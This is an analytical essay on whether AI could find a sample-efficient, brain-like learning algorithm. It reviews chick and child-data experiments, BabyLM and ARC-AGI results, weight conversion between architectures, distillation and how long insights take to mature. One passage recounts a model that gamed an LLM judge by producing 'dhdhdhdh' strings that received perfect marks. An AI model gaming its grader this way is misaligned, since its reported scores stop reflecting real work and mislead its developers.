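A single hard step after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees would fit a sudden jump quite well, since evolution might have had to find several changes together before any of them helped. But it would be odd for such a step to leave the human brain looking so much like a larger ape brain. The step may have involved a change that anatomists can't see, such as an adjustment to how neurons learn. Or the unlikely event may have happened outside the brain, perhaps in how our ancestors lived and shared what they knew, in which case engineers might not need to repeat it.

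## How well do machines learn from as little data as animals get?

Comparing species can't show how much of an animal's skill is inherited. A more direct test is to train a general learning program, with few built-in assumptions, on roughly what a chick sees or a child hears. If the program does as well as the animal, the skill probably doesn't need much inherited detail. If it does badly, we can't tell whether it lacks inherited detail or needs a better general algorithm.

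Researchers can also unintentionally add their own priors through the network's design, altered copies of the training data, or how they set the task.

### Chicks in a simulated chamber

Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent, so a laboratory can control everything they see. Justin Wood's group hatches them in darkness and raises each one alone in a white chamber, where the only objects are images on screens. The chick becomes attached to the first object it sees and stays near it. In a 2013 experiment, each chick spent its first week with one object that it saw from a limited range of angles. In the second week, it had to choose between that object, often from new angles, and an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time with their own object in many more trials than chance would predict. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts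 this "one-shot" learning with the thousands to millions of labelled images that vision programs typically need.

The contrast looks very different if we count images instead of objects. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Wood's group rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around it and recorded up to 80,000 images of what it would have seen. At ten images a second, that is little more than two hours of looking. The group then used the images, without labels, to train vision transformers, a standard type of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. One version learned to treat images close together in time as views of the same thing. The transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

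This is good evidence for the compact-algorithm account of object recognition. The researchers supplied a general assumption that takes only a few lines of code: whatever you see now is probably what you saw a moment ago. But they also trained a simple classifier on labelled images to read out the network's answer, and the chicks had no such help. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable either, because a chick that recognises its object may still wander off.

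Another experiment by the group supports the costly-prior account. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested whether chicks expect an object to stay where it disappeared from view. Eight chicks grew up in a world where objects never hid one another. Another eight saw an object go out of sight and reappear somewhere else thousands of times. Both groups behaved as if hidden objects stay put. A learner that relied on its own experience would have had no reason to expect this in the first group and would have learned the opposite in the second.

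So a chick seems to inherit at least one expectation about objects, even if it can learn what a particular object looks like. An engineer could describe that expectation in a sentence, but nobody knows how many others a chick inherits.

### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues trained a network on video from a head-mounted camera that a boy in Australia wore for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used covered about 1% of his waking life in that period and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match each utterance with the frames recorded at about the same time.

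The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's video. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. On pictures of isolated objects that weren't from the video, the network's score fell to 34.7%, while CLIP was nearly perfect.

The first result suggests that a child could learn some early words by noticing which sights and sounds go together, without inherited rules about what words mean. The second shows that the network could apply little of its learning elsewhere. The network had only a hundredth of the boy's experience, so more video might help. But unlike the boy, it received speech that people had already divided into words.

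### The BabyLM challenge

The largest set of tests on child-sized data is the yearly BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) treats 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child has heard by age 12, and 10 million as roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

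The 2023 winner was ELC-BERT, a network that learned by filling in missing words. It scored higher overall than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens.

| Model | Training text | Grammar | Extra grammar | Understanding | Generalisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
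| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The grammar tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. The understanding tests include questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The generalisation test measures whether a model sorts sentences by their grammar or by a superficial feature, such as whether they contain the word "the".

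ELC-BERT's lead comes almost entirely from the generalisation test, which makes up 20% of the overall score. Without it, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead, at 0.82 to 0.81. The understanding tests also favoured the small models, which got extra training on each task, while Llama 2 got only a few examples in its prompt. The organisers had removed questions containing words that were rare in the small training set, so Llama 2 couldn't benefit from its larger vocabulary.

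Even so, a model trained on about a twenty-thousandth as much text was as good as Llama 2 at recognising grammatical sentences. *AI Learning Efficiency* therefore seems to be wrong, at least about English grammar, when it claims that the approach behind LLMs is fundamentally unable to learn language from mere millions of tokens. The result also means that learning most of these rules doesn't require a detailed inherited grammar.

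Models this small do much worse on tests of world knowledge. The best result in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) was 58.4% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing scores 50%. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one. Entrants who built in assumptions from linguistics tended to do worse, so adding priors by hand doesn't always help.

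Before 2025, entrants could reuse the same text as often as they liked, and those who used more computation did better. From 2025 the organisers limited most models to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best Strict entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit, scored 63.0. In Strict-Small the best entry beat GPT-BERT by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. Adding pictures to the training data hasn't helped, although children presumably learn a lot from what they see.

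The models also can't learn a new task from instructions or examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work that found the circuits LLMs use for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is at least 25 times the Strict word budget, though only a few times the total a model can read when repeats are counted. Young children can follow instructions, so in this respect BabyLM leaves most of the gap between models and children.

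### The 2026 round

The 2026 awards are due at a workshop in late October, but the public leaderboard already has many entries. In the 8 September snapshot, a model designed by an AI research system at Zhejiang University led Strict-Small with an overall score of 42.25 (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The eight best outside entries listed in that paper scored between 40.67 and 41.80. The organisers' baseline, which uses the 2019 GPT-2 design, scored 37.38 according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026).

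The overall score is an average of nine very different measures, so 42.25 doesn't mean the model got 42% of its answers right. On everyday physical reasoning, the models Yang and colleagues compared scored between 36 and 41, and guessing would score 37.5. Some scores may also reflect the design of the test more than what the model learned. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) found that when a French model of this size had to answer with a single token, its results depended mostly on the wording of the question and how the text was split into tokens.

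*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) built a prior into its network's architecture by adding separate machinery for representing how two things are related. The network scored 59.54 on world knowledge, the highest in the Strict track at the time. That is only about one point above the best score of 2024, though the limit on repeated reading makes scores from the two years hard to compare.

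The winning methods in the Multilingual track are further from a child's experience. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) used an LLM to summarise and translate the training text. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised the model's score to 11 points above the baseline, which put it first at the time of submission. The model was trained on a child-sized amount of text, but the LLM that prepared the text had been trained on vastly more.

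BabyLM has produced many small improvements but no sudden jump. That fits the costly-prior account slightly better, but most entrants are university groups that modify existing language models, so they would probably not find the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

### A child also has more computation

BabyLM models get about as many words as a child but far less computation. The larger GPT-BERT baseline has about 120 million weights and processes 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. At the usual six operations per weight per token, training it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A brain running at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much in about 20 minutes, and some 300,000 times as much by the age of 12. Much of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving, but some of a child's advantage could still come from thinking more about each sentence. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes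 Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) chose not to limit computation, partly because entrants seem unlikely to use more than a child does.

Current networks can't keep benefiting from extra computation just by rereading the same text, because they eventually memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens, penalised large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual to prevent memorising, and averaged the predictions of many separately trained networks. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this would match an ordinary method that had about five times as much data.

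A fivefold gain covers about a seventh of the gap between an adult and DeepSeek's model on a logarithmic scale, using the lower estimate of an 80,000-fold gap. The techniques are short and general, as the compact-algorithm account predicts, but each also helps on its own.

### Very small puzzle solvers

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a program learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised facts help little. In one study, the average online worker solved about 77% of a public set of these puzzles.

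*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the company Sapient Intelligence, describes a network with only 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples. The network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail, a design the paper compares to the brain. Sapient reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it keeps hidden and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

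ARC Prize then removed parts of the system one at a time and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of the original, so the brain-like hierarchy contributed little. The network also ran in a loop to improve its previous answer, and the first extra pass added 13 points. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gain to repetition rather than hierarchy.

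Much of the rest came from how Sapient prepared the puzzles. The network trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version, so it had learned particular puzzles more than a general way to solve them.

Sapient had also made up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it and swapping its colours, so the "1,000 examples" became up to a million. These copies build in the human prior that a puzzle's rule doesn't depend on the grid's orientation or on which colours it uses. With eight orientations and nine interchangeable colours, one puzzle has about 2.9 million versions. A person sees immediately that these versions are equivalent, but the network has to learn this from the copies. ARC Prize found that 300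 copies worked almost as well as 1,000.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), kept the loop but not the hierarchy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it has 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network starts with a guess at the answer and working notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. Training took about three days on four H100 chips and used at most 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

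*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this system has many of the same limits. Each training puzzle has an identity label, and accuracy fell to zero when a blank or random label replaced the correct one. The system reached most of its accuracy on the first of its repeated steps. Solving up to 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle and taking a vote added about 11 points.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists it with 76,000 weights and scores of 20% to 34%, depending on the puzzle set. It isn't trained before the test. For each new puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the shortest description of the grids it is given, because a short description probably captures the rule. Of the three, it is the closest to a compact algorithm that learns from almost nothing. But Liao and Gu supplied by hand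 much of what a person would bring to the puzzle, by designing the network so that rotations and colour swaps make no difference to it and by giving it operations suited to grids.

These results show that a short program with well-chosen priors can replace a lot of training in a narrow field. Programmers could state those priors easily because the puzzles are small and artificial. Listing the priors a person relies on to start a company is much harder.

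### How do they compare with frontier models?

The tiny models looked more impressive when they appeared than they do now, because large models have since nearly solved ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for that model, more than twice the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

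ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many moves that takes compared with people, so the benchmark tests sample efficiency fairly directly. The best model scored less than 1% at release. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the organisation's standard software around the model. The score rose to 99.9% with software that used methods people at OpenAI had designed for managing what the model remembers.

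Large models can thus learn some new tasks from a handful of examples, but only after training on trillions of tokens. This matches the costly-prior account of people, in which a large evolutionary search came before quick learning. The match may be weaker than it looks, because developers know about ARC-AGI and can train their models on similar puzzles. The scores also don't show that this ability requires a large search.

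### Contests and companies

Several organisations are now looking for data-efficient algorithms. Most of the published results come from academic contests such as BabyLM and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). The latter received final entries from 18 teams, and the three track winners were all networks trained to fill in missing words. Among companies, Sapient has published a method that outsiders could test part by part, and they found that its most advertised feature contributed little.

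Other groups have mainly announced goals. Sutskever thinks people have a better way of learning, and Safe Superintelligence is looking for it. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with programs that search for other programs. He hopes this approach will learn from as few examples as people do. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory launched in January 2026 with $180 million, wants to train capable models on far less data.

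Investors have funded these attempts, which makes it less likely that a compact algorithm has gone unfound simply because nobody with money was looking, though it doesn't show that one exists. At the cautious price of $1.4 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $180 million would pay for nearly 130 training runs, each using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime.

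## Can a new algorithm take its priors from pretrained models?

A group that discovers a better learning algorithm could build on an existing LLM rather than start from scratch as BabyLM entrants do. The LLM's developers have already paid to train it on trillions of tokens. If much of a child's efficiency comes from the starting point evolution supplied, a pretrained model might be a substitute that engineers can copy.

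### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, the network learns to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called this "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*). Nobody knows how to run evolution again, but a network that imitates internet documents also ends up with a lot of built-in ability, and developers can then improve it by trial and error.

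One of Karpathy's projects at OpenAI was an agent that lacked such a starting point. It was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Today's agents of this kind are built on top of LLMs and are far more competent.

In his early 2026 interview, Byrnes cited a study suggesting that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. When a model gave a correct answer after trial-and-error training, the same model before that training could usually find the answer within a thousand attempts. Trial and error had therefore contributed about 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,000), and pretraining had contributed nearly everything else. Byrnes added that AI companies may have better methods that they don't publish.

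Patel objected that evolution, limited by the size of the genome, must have supplied a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but argued that during pretraining the network both memorises facts and develops general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. On this view, pretraining is partly an outer search, and learning from the prompt is the inner learning it produces. Unlike a person, though, an LLM normally loses what it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends.

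Karpathy wants to remove most of the facts from pretrained models and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". He guesses that a core with a billion weights could be very good, and Patel suspects it could be much smaller. At one byte per weight, a billion weights fill 1 GB, or 16 times the size of the useful part of the genome. A core like that would be much closer to what a child inherits than today's models are, but separating it from the facts is still a research problem.

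The comparison also breaks down because evolution and pretraining draw on different sources. Evolution kept whatever helped animals to reproduce. Pretraining copies people who had already evolved, grown up and gone to school, so it includes much that no genome contains, but it misses things that people never write down. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out, LLMs have memorised the books about driving and still can't drive a car. If a child learns quickly because inherited drives direct its attention, text may contain little trace of those drives.

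### Reusing the weights

The most direct way to borrow from a pretrained model is to copy its weights into the new system. But weights are useful only in the calculation they were trained for, so even a small change to that calculation can make them useless. *Flexformer* (2026) reports an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. When researchers replaced one type of calculation in the model with an approximation that needs less compute, its scores on several language tests collapsed. When they first trained a replacement to imitate the original calculation, the model recovered nearly all of its performance.

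That calculation is attention, which transformers, the networks behind nearly all LLMs, use to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the latest query with the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *w*(*q*ₜ, *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The weight *w* rises exponentially with how well the query matches the key. The network has to store every key and value, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. But if *w* is just the product of the query and the key, the network can keep a running total instead:

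*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ, and *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

*S* is a table that stays the same size however long the text gets. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, use such a table and add rules for how old information fades. They also compute something like queries, keys and values, so they can start with the weights a transformer uses for this.

Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, used this similarity to convert Qwen3, a family of transformers from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their procedure was:

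1. Choose half of the attention layers to replace, and copy every weight that still has a place in the new network.
2. Train each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced.
3. Train the whole network to predict text.

Alibaba had trained the model with 8 billion weights on 36 trillion tokens. The conversion used fewer than 150 billion, or about 0.4% as many. At six operations per weight per token, the conversion took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 1.7 × 10²⁴ for the original training. At the cautious price of $1.4 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the conversion would cost about $10,000 and the original training $2.4 million.

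The converted version of a larger, 32-billion-weight model beat the original by 3.8 points on reasoning tests. An unconverted copy that got the same extra training scored within about 1% of the converted one, so most of the gain came from the training. The conversion mainly made the model more efficient, roughly halving the memory it needed for long texts and letting it produce text about twice as fast.

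In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced every attention layer in a billion-weight model. Earlier attempts to convert attention directly into a state-space network had worked badly, so the team first trained a simplified form of attention and then used it as the starting point for the new network. After 10 billion tokens of training, the new network's perplexity was 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. A perplexity of 14 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 14 equally likely options. The converted network did worse on some tasks that depend on recalling details from the prompt, as one would expect of a network that stores the prompt in a table of fixed size.

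Several earlier projects had made similar conversions. MOHAWK trained a state-space network to match a transformer's outputs in three stages. LoLCATs kept exact attention for the most recent tokens and approximated it for the rest. ARWKV turned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models into a recurrent design which, like a state-space network, carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute because it trains each replacement layer separately. A few methods approximate attention closely enough to need no new training, but *ET* (2026) notes that most conversions lose quality without further training.

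The old and new networks in these results were closely related. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that a transformer is mathematically a special case of a state-space system. They also kept the layers outside attention, which hold most of a typical transformer's weights. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) describes a procedure for comparing new designs by conversion, but it works only for designs that use queries, keys and values. All of these projects changed how a network stores recent text but still trained it with backpropagation.

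Byrnes has in mind a different way of learning. If his algorithm has nothing that corresponds to a query or a key, engineers may have no way to transfer a pretrained transformer's weights into it. But a new learning rule could also work on ordinary transformers, and developers could then apply it to existing models without converting them.

### Learning from what a model writes

An algorithm that can't use an LLM's weights can still learn from its outputs. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network. This gives the student more information from each sentence than the text alone would. After "She poured the milk into the", a book supplies one next word, while a teacher supplies a probability for "jug", "glass", "bowl" and everything else in its vocabulary. Karpathy says distillation works extremely well and that developers almost certainly used it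 for nearly every small model.

The student can have a completely different design from the teacher, but it learns only from the teacher's answers and has to develop its own way of producing them. It also copies the teacher's mistakes. Another problem is that LLM text lacks variety. Karpathy complains that ChatGPT has only about three jokes, and that an LLM asked ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter will give much the same answer each time. Each answer looks fine on its own, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse.

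Developers can avoid some of this by using an LLM to select human text rather than generate new text. Karpathy says a typical pretraining document is garbage, such as a string of stock-ticker symbols. He thinks an LLM could pick out the parts that teach reasoning, and a much smaller model could then learn from them.

An LLM could also set exercises, build simulated worlds for a new learner to explore, and mark its attempts. The learner would draw its own conclusions, and the borrowed prior would affect only what it practises and what counts as success. Inherited drives may do something similar for a child. The marking is the weak point of this approach. Karpathy describes a model that learned to solve maths problems with an LLM as the judge. Its scores suddenly became perfect, but its answers began normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". This string had never appeared in the judge's training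 data, and the judge happened to give it full marks.

Developers can teach the judge to reject that string, but the model will find another. Karpathy thinks this kind of training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000. A more efficient learner would probably find the loopholes sooner. An automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, is much harder to fool, but many tasks don't have one.

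Another option is to leave the LLM unchanged and let the new learner query it. This works even if the two systems have nothing in common. The learner still has to be able to form useful queries and interpret the answers. Karpathy thinks even a cognitive core would need some general knowledge because it couldn't look everything up.

The LLM could also be the main system, with the new algorithm as an added part. Karpathy compares the transformer to a piece of cortex because it can find patterns in almost any kind of data, and he thinks LLMs lack counterparts to several other parts of the brain. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of those older parts, similarly expected AGI to be an LLM with some extra pieces. Byrnes, who thinks the missing piece is the cortex itself, compares LLMs to aeroplanes and brain-like AI to rockets, and argues that inventing a heat tile for rockets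 doesn't help anyone build a better aeroplane. If he is right, LLM developers will have little use for parts of the new algorithm, and may not notice how far it has come.

### Would imitation help or hinder?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers will find a way to combine brain-like AI with imitation. People learn relatively little by imitation, but he suspects that a modified version of the brain's algorithm would do better if it also used 10²⁶ FLOP to imitate the best available data. The combination could be useful before the algorithm was complete, so the new kind of AI would join the existing trend instead of starting below it and quickly overtaking it.

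Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something odd, she may ask him what he means. An LLM trained on Bob's sentence instead becomes more likely to produce it in the same context. Byrnes thinks Alice would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat Bob automatically. He objects to a system that turns its predictions directly into its own behaviour, though he agrees that it helps Alice to know what Bob would say.

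Greenblatt answered that LLMs do more than repeat sentences, since training on random programs from the internet makes them better at many other things. He also thought Byrnes was asking the wrong question, because even if a brain-like algorithm has no direct use for imitation, developers can change the algorithm or combine it with something else.

An experience Karpathy described supports Byrnes's worry. In autumn 2025 he wrote a small chatbot program in an unusual style, and coding models kept trying to put standard parts back in. The usual approach was so common in their training data that they misinterpreted his. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but a strong prior can still make it harder to develop something new.

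Alice already knows a great deal when she meets Bob, which makes her a misleading example in one respect. A learner that knows nothing might gain more from copying at first and could stop later. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to imitate strong human players before it improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year and a half later, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Imitation helped DeepMind produce a useful system earlier, as Greenblatt expects, but its best system didn't use imitation, which is what Byrnes expects.

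As a fallback, Byrnes argues that his forecast isn't contradicted if a mixture of imitation and brain-like learning is no better than an LLM, because the forecast covers only the short period between AI first doing something LLMs can't and superintelligence. That is consistent, but it leaves out mixtures that are moderately better than LLMs. A system that could keep learning a job for a month but still made mistakes a good employee wouldn't would be valuable without being superintelligent. The story about Alice gives no reason to think such systems are impossible.

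### What borrowing does to suddenness

Borrowed priors can make progress more gradual. A new algorithm that starts from an existing model's weights will usually begin at about that model's level, so its first version can already earn money. Other people can also measure what the algorithm adds to that model. Conversion also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, compared three types of state-space layer without pretraining a large model for each. When many groups can run such tests, they are more likely to find improvements one at a time.

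Borrowing priors can also make progress more sudden, because the expensive training is finished before anyone has the insight. Karpathy thinks that people move some of what they learned during the day into long-term memory while they sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent. Suppose somebody found a method that let an LLM keep learning for months, and adding it to an existing model took only 0.4% as much training as the original run. The table shows what this would mean for a model the size of Grok 4, if the original training took 100 days.

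| Way of using the new method | FLOP | Cost at the cautious price | Time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model from scratch | 5 × 10²⁶ | $700 million | 100 days |
| Train from scratch with a tenth of the computation | 5 × 10²⁵ | $70 million | 10 days |
| Add it to the existing model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | 10 hours |

Testing would take longer than ten hours, but every company with a strong model could make the change within weeks of learning the method. AI would improve suddenly across the industry, though no company would necessarily get far ahead. But a company that kept the method secret could apply it to its own best model and gain a large lead.

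The costly-prior account's case for gradual arrival assumes that engineers still have to search for the priors that evolution found. If pretrained models already contain a good enough substitute, that case is weaker, because most of the useful partial results are already on the market and the remaining step could be large.

The 0.4% comes from swapping one kind of memory for a similar one, and a method for lasting learning might need much more. Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can add real continual learning to LLMs. He expects a model that trains on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes, which would lead to more mistakes. Training on unselected output wouldn't help either, because a model already predicts its own output as well as anything could. One reader replied that agents could run experiments and ask people to review their conclusions, then train only on what held up. Whether that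 works depends on how many mistakes the checks catch.

### Who could do it?

Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, have published their conversion code, and they say it can use any transformer with public weights as a source. Converting the Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights would take about $40,000 of computation, which many university groups could afford. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so by the same arithmetic it would cost about as much to convert. In practice it would be harder, because all trillion weights have to be in memory. The team also tested no model with more than 32 billion weights.

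OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders can use only the text these models produce, and the companies' terms forbid training competing models on it. A small group with a new method would therefore probably start from an open model, and it would lose little by doing so if DeepSeek is right that its models are only months behind the best. A method that added several years' worth of progress would put the group ahead of everyone else until a larger company found out how it worked.

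### If LLMs get there first

All of this may matter less if LLMs become AGI without a new algorithm. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think about the future as if LLMs will lead to superintelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks in general, as increasingly likely to be the final approach to AI. It proposes seeking human-like generalisation within deep learning by training networks with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the weight adjustments.

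A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought companies wouldn't put their full effort into finding a different approach until larger models stopped bringing improvements, which might not happen before AGI. In that case, AGI could arrive without a compact algorithm even if one exists, so a gradual arrival wouldn't show that the brain's efficiency depends on costly priors.

The remaining question would be how quickly AGI becomes cheap. If the first one took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, it would cost $14 billion at the cautious price, and only a few companies could build it. If researchers then learned to train one with 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cost $1.4 million. If efficiency tripled every year, closing that gap would take more than eight years, or less if the first AGI did much of the research. A single insight could close it at once. Thousands of organisations could then afford to train a system that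 only a few had been able to build, though AI wouldn't immediately be able to do anything new.

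## How long does an insight take to become a working system?

Someone who discovered the brain's learning algorithm would still need time to turn it into a machine that does something valuable. During this maturation time, rivals and governments would have a chance to notice.

The answer depends heavily on which date counts as the start. In 1805, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had the basic idea of the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, but the version that computers use dates from 1965. The idea took 160 years to become widely useful if the start is 1805, but almost no time if it is 1965, because engineers by then had computers to run it on. The table below gives the time from when researchers publish a core idea in a form that others can build on to when a system makes strong practical use of it.

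| Core idea | Published | Strong practical use | Gap | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years | Graphics chips, labelled photographs, many small tricks |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 years | 14,000 times more computation, text from the web |
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5½ years | The above, plus training on human ratings and a chat page |
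| Diffusion models | March 2015 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 7½ years | A simpler training method, captioned pictures, attention from researchers |
| Written-out reasoning in LLMs | January 2022 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2½ years | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |

Researchers had worked out the mathematics of backpropagation before 1986, when a paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular. Yann LeCun used it in 1989 to train a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used similar networks to read cheques. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that Sutskever built with two colleagues in 2012, needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and two gaming chips, neither of which anybody had in 1986. It also relied on many small improvements to how networks start, learn and avoid memorising their training data. *AI Generations* (2025),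 a history of the field, says the breakthrough couldn't have happened without decades of earlier work on algorithms.

The transformer needed no such wait. In the original paper, the smaller version translated English into German better than the best earlier single model, with about a sixth of the training computation. Later progress came mostly from scaling it up, and OpenAI could buy the chips as soon as it was willing to pay for them.

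Diffusion models are the closest precedent for the obscure algorithm that Byrnes imagines. They learn to remove noise from pictures, so they can start with pure noise and end with a new picture. For five years few people worked on them, because a rival method produced better images. Then a 2020 paper simplified the training, and within about a year diffusion models had overtaken the rival. Computation wasn't the main obstacle, since the developers of Stable Diffusion said training it cost only about $600,000.

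Reasoning models had the shortest gap between insight and working system, although reinforcement learning is decades old. In January 2025 DeepSeek described rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. A weaker starting model would have found too few correct answers to learn from, as happened with Karpathy's early web agent.

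So the long gap came from missing chips and data, and the short ones came after these were in place. A new learning algorithm would already have plenty of chips, text and video available, which is a reason to expect a gap of a few years rather than decades. But the table contains only famous successes chosen in hindsight, so it can't yet include an idea published in 2015 that will first matter in 2035.

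### Byrnes's three to six years

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes estimated how long brain-like AI would take to go from an insight to a working system. He started from the seven years deep learning took to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion weights, in 2019. During that time Google and Facebook released the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, and Google built its first TPU chips. Byrnes thought much of this would carry over to a new algorithm, along with the investors and trained engineers, so he shortened the seven years to a median of three to six. He warned that he didn't know the history of deep learning well.

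He then estimated how much time training would add. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so a 10²⁴ FLOP lifetime would take 140 days if the new algorithm could be spread across chips equally well. One or two full-length runs might be enough after some small experiments. He thought it plausible that getting from understanding the algorithm to training transformative AI on an industrial scale would take less than ten years.

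This seems to clash with his 2025 estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, but the two estimates have different starting points. The earlier estimate measures from when somebody understands the algorithm and has only a student's rough code. The 2025 estimate measures from when the system first does something that reminds people of AGI. Both could be right if, say, the new AI looked irrelevant for four years and fifteen people then finished the work in two.

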